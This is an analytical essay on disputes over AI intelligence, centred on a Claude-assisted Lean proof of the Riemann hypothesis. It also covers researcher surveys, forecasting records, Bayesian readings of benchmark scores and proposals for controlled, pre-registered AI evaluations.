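Aaronson's title was a joke about the phrase "stochastic parrots". Many readers thought he meant the insult seriously and scolded him, and he added a note saying how funny he found this. He doesn't state an argument, but the obvious one is that a parrot couldn't have done the mathematics.

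Proofs of open problems are strong evidence against the idea that language models stitch words together haphazardly. Guessing until the proof checker Lean accepted something would not explain Claude's success. If an argument has thirty steps, with ten plausible options at each, there are 10³⁰ possible arguments, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need over thirty trillion years to try them all. The system must therefore have some way of identifying promising options.

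The Riemann proof is a weaker argument against Emily Bender's claim that language models only manipulate linguistic form. Lean's kernel also checked the proof only by manipulating symbols, without understanding what a prime number is, and formal mathematics is the one subject where correct symbol manipulation is enough for a valid proof. Bender could therefore accept the proof and still say that Claude doesn't know what "coconut" means. But she would find it harder to defend the claim she made with Koller that even three plus five was beyond a pure language model.

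Others, including Chen and colleagues in Nature in February, have accused the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Gary Marcus's record partly supports this complaint. In a co-written reply to Chen and colleagues, he dismissed AI's solutions to Erdős problems because the problems weren't prominent and the techniques were known. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the most prominent problems in mathematics, and in November he objected mainly to the human help and the special tools. But his central claim, that these systems lack general competence, hasn't changed. He also predicted in 2024 that formally checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

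In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) defends moving the goalposts by comparing mathematicians to gold appraisers. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. This is a good defence of mathematicians who value a proof less once machines can produce proofs easily, but it doesn't help anyone who wrongly predicted that machines couldn't produce them.

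### Human guidance and Deep Blue

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives reasons not to conclude too much from it. One is that Alpöge guided Claude extensively over months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have solved the problem alone, and says that if AGI had arrived, the proof would not have needed a human mathematician.

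He is right that Alpöge mattered. Alpöge says he chose the toy setting and the direction, and it is hard to know how far Claude would have got with a weaker partner. The inference from this to "not AGI" is much less convincing, because people need collaborators too. Andrew Wiles, whose general intelligence nobody doubts, left a gap in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and repaired it with Richard Taylor's help.

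Other results also suggest that expert guidance isn't always necessary. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check the work, while the humans did little more than tell it to keep going and believe in itself. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. A model produced the invariant subspace counterexample, and people confirmed the argument afterwards. In each case, the company that built the system supplied the information about how much help it had, but three such cases make it unlikely that these results always depend on guidance from an expert like Alpöge.

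Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. This is a poor analogy for the systems, because Deep Blue was built to play chess, while Claude belongs to a family of models that also write programs, draft articles and learn unfamiliar games. "Brute force" is also a poor description of a five-page paper. It looked more apt for the 17 million lines, but most of those were standard theory that Lean's library lacked, and the length fell by more than 99% within five days. Marcus also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's note had already described the chain of theta lifts, although specialists still have to judge how new it is.

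The analogy is stronger as a point about feedback. The rules of chess determine who has won and Lean determines whether a proof is valid, so neither result depends on anyone's opinion. A developer can therefore train a system on a huge number of attempts, and the system can discard its own mistakes before anyone sees them. Marcus notes that nothing like Lean exists for medicine or business. Epoch's tests on its own office work support him, since no model met the standard for an employee even in the month of the Riemann proof. Williams, who is more excited by the proof than Marcus, also takes seriously the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

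The proof is therefore weak evidence that Claude could run a law firm, but it is good evidence against the suspicion that AI companies had only been solving famous mathematical problems that happened to suit machines. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign to watch for. Critics chose this target decades ago, so a company could not have selected it afterwards for being easy. Chen and colleagues reserved their top tier of evidence for revolutionary discoveries, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a reasonable candidate.

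### Proofs that people can't read

Some mathematicians and philosophers object to calling the Lean code a proof at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a mathematical proof gives you your own reason to believe a result, because in principle you can go through it yourself without trusting anyone, whereas you mostly have to take a doctor's word that a drug works. A proof can do this only if people can understand and share it. Most published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation of why they are convincing anyway is that someone could expand them into complete formal proofs. Many people therefore regard the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider this, and they want an ideal that includes understanding.

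The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is angrier. The association said that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that AI companies are putting technical validity above clarity and accountability. It also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. A few hours later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof.

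Part of this dispute is about what "proof" means. If De Toffoli and Duede want to keep the word for arguments that people can follow, then Alpöge and Claude produced something else. But every nontrivial zero still lies on the critical line, and mathematicians can use that fact in their own work. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and where it was the only unproved assumption, their conclusions are now theorems.

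Mathematicians have also accepted results that no one person could check by reading. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to go through well over a thousand cases. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Many mathematicians dislike such proofs, but they don't regard the theorems as open. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that people at least understood the overall strategy of both proofs. People barely understood the strategy of the Riemann proof on 20 November, but they understood it much better with Rubinstein's draft and the shorter code.

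De Toffoli and Duede's strongest point is that mathematicians mainly wanted to learn why the hypothesis is true. Hardly any of them doubted it, so a proof that only made them certain gave them a small part of what they wanted. Aaronson, who has no sympathy for the description of AI models as parrots, agrees with De Toffoli and Duede here. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

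But this complaint is about one very long proof and doesn't apply to AI proofs in general. A specialist can read the invariant subspace paper in an afternoon, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of its construction. The paper meets De Toffoli and Duede's conditions as well as most papers by humans do, so the label "empty triumph" doesn't fit it well.

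### Whether Claude understands its proofs

None of this settles whether Claude understands what it has proved, because a system might understand a proof that no person can follow, or produce a readable proof without understanding it.

Claude's explanations of its work are only modest evidence of understanding, since an earlier version misdescribed its own method of adding two numbers. The rewrite of the Riemann proof is better evidence. Volunteers could remove only 8% of the code with automatic tools, which could only find lines that nothing else used. To remove more than 99%, someone had to see what each part was for and find a shorter way to do it. A student who can restate a long proof in a fraction of the space usually understands it. However, Sernau and several colleagues also worked on the rewrite, and they haven't separated their contribution from Claude's.

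People also judge a student's understanding by whether the student can extend an argument. Alpöge wrote that the method extended easily to the generalized hypothesis, and he expects it to prove an even broader version. If Claude adapted the argument to a new family of functions without his help, it would be hard to argue that Claude had just stumbled on a string of symbols that Lean happened to accept.

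Researchers could also make a small change to a theorem, as Tomer Ullman did to the bag of popcorn, and see whether Claude notices what follows. To test the Lean code, Go Check Yourself removed the requirement that the invariant subspace be closed, and the proof no longer worked. The altered theorem is false. If you start with any point other than zero, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and collect every finite combination of the results, the operator never moves anything out of this collection. The collection is too small to fill a Hilbert space, so every operator has an invariant subspace if the subspace needn't be closed. A mathematician who understood the counterexample could point to the step that fails and say why. Claude should be able to do the same without running Lean, and for altered theorems that appear in no textbook.

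## Why researchers read the same results differently

Even if Claude could identify the step that fails, researchers would probably disagree about what that meant, as they did in all seven cases so far. They were often arguing about different questions. Some disputed what had happened or whether the test was fair. Others accepted the score but disputed whether it reflected a general capability, or whether such a capability would amount to intelligence.

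| Case | What happened | Fairness of the test | Score to capability | Meaning of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Hardly disputed | The persona prompt | How much small talk can test | Main dispute |
| Human exams and psychology tests | GPT-4's percentile; leaked questions | Missing human comparisons | Main dispute | Hardly disputed |
| Changed questions | Whether models stopped early | Main dispute: output limits and impossible puzzles | Slips or missing ability | Whether exact bookkeeping is reasoning |
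| ARC-AGI | Undisclosed training data | Main dispute: the two harnesses | Unintended rules | Whether efficiency is what counts |
| Composite scores and task length | Hardly disputed | Choice and weighting of tasks | Main dispute: whether scores carry over to work | Whether one factor is one ability |
| Inner world models | Whether a network had found the law | How Vafa's team encoded positions | Whether the model uses what a probe finds | Main dispute |
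| Mathematical proofs | Settled within days | Human guidance | Whether it extends beyond checkable work | Main dispute |

Identifying the main dispute is partly a matter of judgement, but some kinds of dispute are clearly easier to settle than others. Researchers usually settled factual disputes quickly, except where a company kept its training data secret. They could settle much of the argument about fairness by rerunning the test under other conditions, as OpenAI did with its two settings for ARC-AGI-3. Arguments about capability took longer, but evidence did change them. For example, Kosinski's stricter scoring showed that Ullman had been right about GPT-3. Arguments about meaning have hardly progressed since Searle described his Chinese room in 1980.

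### Two researchers and one score

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how two careful people can disagree about a score that neither of them disputes. If U means "the model understands" and S means "the model gets a high score", then:

P(U given S) = P(S given U) × P(U) ÷ [P(S given U) × P(U) + P(S given not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a probability P(U) of 0.5 that a model understands arithmetic. They agree that a model that understands it would get a high score with probability 0.9. For a model that doesn't, Ana puts the probability of a high score at 0.1, while Ben, who worries about shortcuts and leaked questions, puts it at 0.8. The model then gets a high score.

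- Ana: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90
- Ben: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53

Ana is now fairly confident, and Ben has barely changed his mind. They started with the same opinion of the model, so they differ now only because they disagree about how easily a model can get that score without understanding.

A third researcher, Cleo, agrees with Ana about the test but started out much more sceptical, at 0.1. The high score brings her to 0.50, close to Ben's answer. But if the model does well on more exams of the same kind, and the results are independent, six high scores bring Cleo to over 0.99 and Ben only to 0.67. This may be why a run of new benchmark records convinces some doubters but not others.

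Ben needs a different kind of test. Suppose someone rewrites the questions so that the shortcuts no longer work, and Ben now agrees with Ana that a model without understanding would pass only one time in ten. If the model that scored high on the first test also passes this one, Ana's probability that it understands rises to 0.99 and Ben's to 0.91. If it fails, Ana's falls to 0.50 and Ben's to 0.11.

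Someone who accepts Searle's argument considers the two probabilities equal, so their answer stays at 0.5 however the model does on any test.

### Surveys of researchers

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the respondents, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when the model could also learn from images or other sensory data. But only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents must have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text even though text-only tests couldn't measure that understanding.

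The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. The even split therefore reflects disagreement about what the word means as well as about machines. The results come from 327 people, about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

The respondents also guessed what their colleagues would say, and some guesses were far off. They expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They expected 65% to say that the field focused too much on benchmark scores, but 88% did.

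In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field (AAAI (2025)) that included a survey of 475 people. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 60% expected that human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. The 76%'s prediction is hard to judge because nobody specified what would count as a current approach. Someone who answered "unlikely" could see the successes of reasoning models as proof that they were wrong or as the change they thought was needed.

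Wording can greatly affect the results of such surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

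Experts who met in person also disagreed about terms. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), participants walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They ended up scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in a machine or whether machines reason at all.

The newest surveys suggest that people may agree more about AI's present abilities than about its future ones. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level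 discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

Experience may explain part of the gap. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's staff write a lot of code, which AI does well, so both groups could be right about their own jobs but wrong to generalise from them. None of the questions in these findings asked about understanding, so people who agree on what AI can do now could still disagree about what those abilities amount to.

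### Goalposts and dated predictions

Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of naming a test and then rejecting it when a machine passes, and sceptics accuse enthusiasts of weakening the definition of AGI until existing systems meet it. Readers can check either charge against what people wrote before the results came in.

In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue reached that level in the 1990s, he concluded that chess needed less thought than he had supposed. He was right to think it far more likely than before that a program could win without general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess. But anyone who has made this correction several times should be less confident in their judgment of whether the next task requires intelligence.

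The Turing test is a weaker example of skeptics changing their standards than it seems. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge centre for AI research, notes that the field had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, so most researchers who dismissed GPT-4.5's 73% score on it were repeating an old opinion. Marcus's changing objections to the mathematical proofs are a better example.

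Some sceptical predictions can't be refuted. LeCun and Browning set no deadline for their claim about systems trained on language alone, which they said would hold even if training went on until "the heat death of the universe" (quoted in The Yale Review). It also doesn't cover the leading companies' current models, which are no longer trained on language alone. In the 2022 survey, half the respondents agreed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning, a claim which can't be refuted while any important problem remains unsolved.

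Enthusiasts have the worse record over the long run. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took forty years, and proving theorems of undoubted importance took nearly seventy. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) takes a generation to be about 30 years, and by that measure Minsky was clearly wrong.

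More recent forecasts have often been too cautious instead. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Neither thought it likely, but AI reached that level in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much on this subject (16 ÷ 8), which is a modest change. Chollet was also too cautious about ARC-AGI-3, and the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was nine years late. These forecasts are mostly about mathematics and puzzles, where answers are easy to check, so forecasts about office work or medicine may not be too cautious as well.

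Whether Chen and colleagues lowered the standard for AGI, as Marcus and his co-authors charge, depends on which earlier standard is used for comparison. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues require neither autonomy nor economic value, so their standard is lower than OpenAI's, and results on Epoch's office tasks suggest that current models would not meet OpenAI's. But their standard is higher than five minutes of convincing conversation, and they had never endorsed OpenAI's definition. Marcus and his co-authors would have a stronger case against a company that changed its own definition after a disappointing result.

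Bets avoid some of this because both parties must agree on terms beforehand. Miles Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with judges to decide. One task is to convert ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check, and another is to learn almost any new video game within hours. The Lean proofs and ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that AI is close to doing both. A third task, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, looks much further off and will be harder to judge. All ten tasks are about what AI can do, and nobody has found terms for a bet on whether it understands.

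### Employment, discipline and money

A researcher's employer may affect how they read a score, and the 2022 survey offers some support for this. In universities, 82% of respondents said that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% in industry. Industry respondents were also less keen on borrowing ideas from other sciences (68% against 85%).

But employment predicted little about whether researchers thought language models could understand language. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between a group and an answer, and none links job sector to this question. Any such correlation can't have been much above 0.19, the weakest on the list. Geography was a better predictor, with 61% in the United States agreeing that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, although both groups could read about the same models.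 Different research traditions or different uses of the word "understand" might explain this. Even so, opinions varied more within each group than between groups.

Researchers' opinions on one question predicted their opinions on related questions better than their employer or country did. People who thought a text-only model could understand were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI (correlation 0.42) and less likely to think that language technology would need explicit linguistic structure (−0.38). This fits the idea that researchers bring a general outlook to each new result. Michael and colleagues rightly warn that the correlations are too weak to sort people into two camps.

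In the seven cases, researchers' views often don't match what their employers' interests would suggest. Four university academics made the boldest claim that AGI had arrived. Sutskever runs an AI company but says that models generalise badly, and LeCun called LLMs a dead end while working for Meta. Sceptics can have interests too, since a critic with a newsletter or a book to sell does better when the criticism seems relevant.

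Commercial interest shows more clearly in which results reach the public. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes how chief executives now recite their models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to shareholders, and how one newcomer's success on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world. A bad score can have just as large an effect. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recalls a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the leading AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding for years.

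The Yale Review points out that companies also choose which scores to announce, usually ones on which the new model beats its rivals. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and each wins ten by luck. Each company can publish ten true results, and a reader who sees only one announcement will think that model is better than it is.

Anthropic's surveys warrant similar caution. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now public and worth $1 trillion. Any staff who own shares therefore have a reason to hope that AI will advance quickly. But if self-interest had simply inflated their answers, they would probably have rated present systems more highly than the public did. Optimists may also be more likely to join an AI company.

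Language can also serve commercial purposes. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, and that companies and researchers benefit from the richer meaning but fall back on the narrow one when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a well-known paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps, left open whether a network that does so is "actually 'reasoning'", despite its title. LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that anyone has to intend this. That is sensible, but it also makes the accusation hard to refute.

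Benchmark names cause the same confusion. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* quotes Mitchell as saying that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. Critics can exploit the ambiguity too. Someone who says a model "can't reason" may mean only that it has no inner life, but listeners will expect it to fail at logic puzzles.

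### Controls borrowed from the study of babies

In a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, Melanie Mitchell proposed six principles for testing AI, which she set out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Beware of seeing human qualities that aren't there | A monkey's "smile" is a sign of terror |
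| Doubt every hypothesis and design controls for rival explanations | Clever Hans and the hidden questioner |
| Vary the questions | Letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet |
| Ask how the system gets its answers | Some children can count before they know what numbers mean |
| Separate competence from performance | A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may still know it exists |
| Study the errors and publish negative results | GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unusual piece of text |

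Her longest example concerns babies. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helpful triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. They changed which scenes included the bouncing and found that the babies' choices depended on the bouncing rather than the helping. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the circle's goal unclear. In 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

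This is the kind of evidence Ben wants. A good control makes a system less likely to pass a test without the ability, and the principle about competence makes a capable system less likely to fail for an irrelevant reason. Asking how a system works can also help measure how often it passes without the ability. In the ConceptARC experiment, models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the grids they got right, and people did so for about 90%. The models' stated rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong, which makes it more likely that the models had used those rules.

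AI models change so quickly that disputes about them are hard to settle. Researchers argued about the babies from 2007 to 2024, and babies changed little in that time, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could test it in longer conversations. Mitchell complains that people dismiss sceptical findings because AI is improving so fast. Those people have a point about old models, since a failure by GPT-3 is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. But researchers can keep a well-designed control and run it on every new model, which would also show whether a weakness was disappearing.

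### Rankings instead of scores

Hardt would trust benchmarks for the more modest purpose of ranking models. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rule of keeping test questions locked away and the field still made progress. He argues that this was possible because the rankings were reliable even though the scores weren't. ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, tested how well programs labelled photographs. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a collection made to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, the models finished in the same order, although their scores changed.

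That stability depended on conditions that LLMs don't meet. The older models were all trained on the same images, while each LLM is trained on its own mixture of web text, so a worse model may score higher because it had more training relevant to the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on a task before comparing them. This is fair, but it requires access that companies don't always allow.

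Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Adding weaker models can reverse the order of two others, even though neither of those two has changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two models that trail both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2, while B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead.

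Even a perfectly stable ranking of models wouldn't settle whether benchmarks measure intelligence. Rankings help people choose between models and can show that one design is better than another, but they don't show what the models are better at. If someone had ranked several horses by how well they tapped out sums, Clever Hans might have come first every time even though he couldn't add.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

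Other researchers propose settling the terms first. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, offer a framework for describing AI systems in relation to human cognitive abilities. The August 2026 article in Science that CHIA reports recommends nearly the opposite, that researchers stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Some organisers of the Stanford HAI workshop have begun a shared dictionary of AI abilities, which might at least help people use the same word for the same thing.

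Researchers could also register predictions before a test. Ana and Ben would each write down how likely a model is to pass if it understands and if it doesn't, and which result would change their minds. A judge would then run the test on a model that neither had seen. This would prevent them from making excuses afterwards, and it would show whether either had given the same probability in both cases.

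Scientists who study consciousness have tried something similar. Supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance on experiments for which the theories made different predictions, and other researchers carried them out. The results, published in Nature in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but each now has to explain why specific predictions failed in a test it had accepted as fair.
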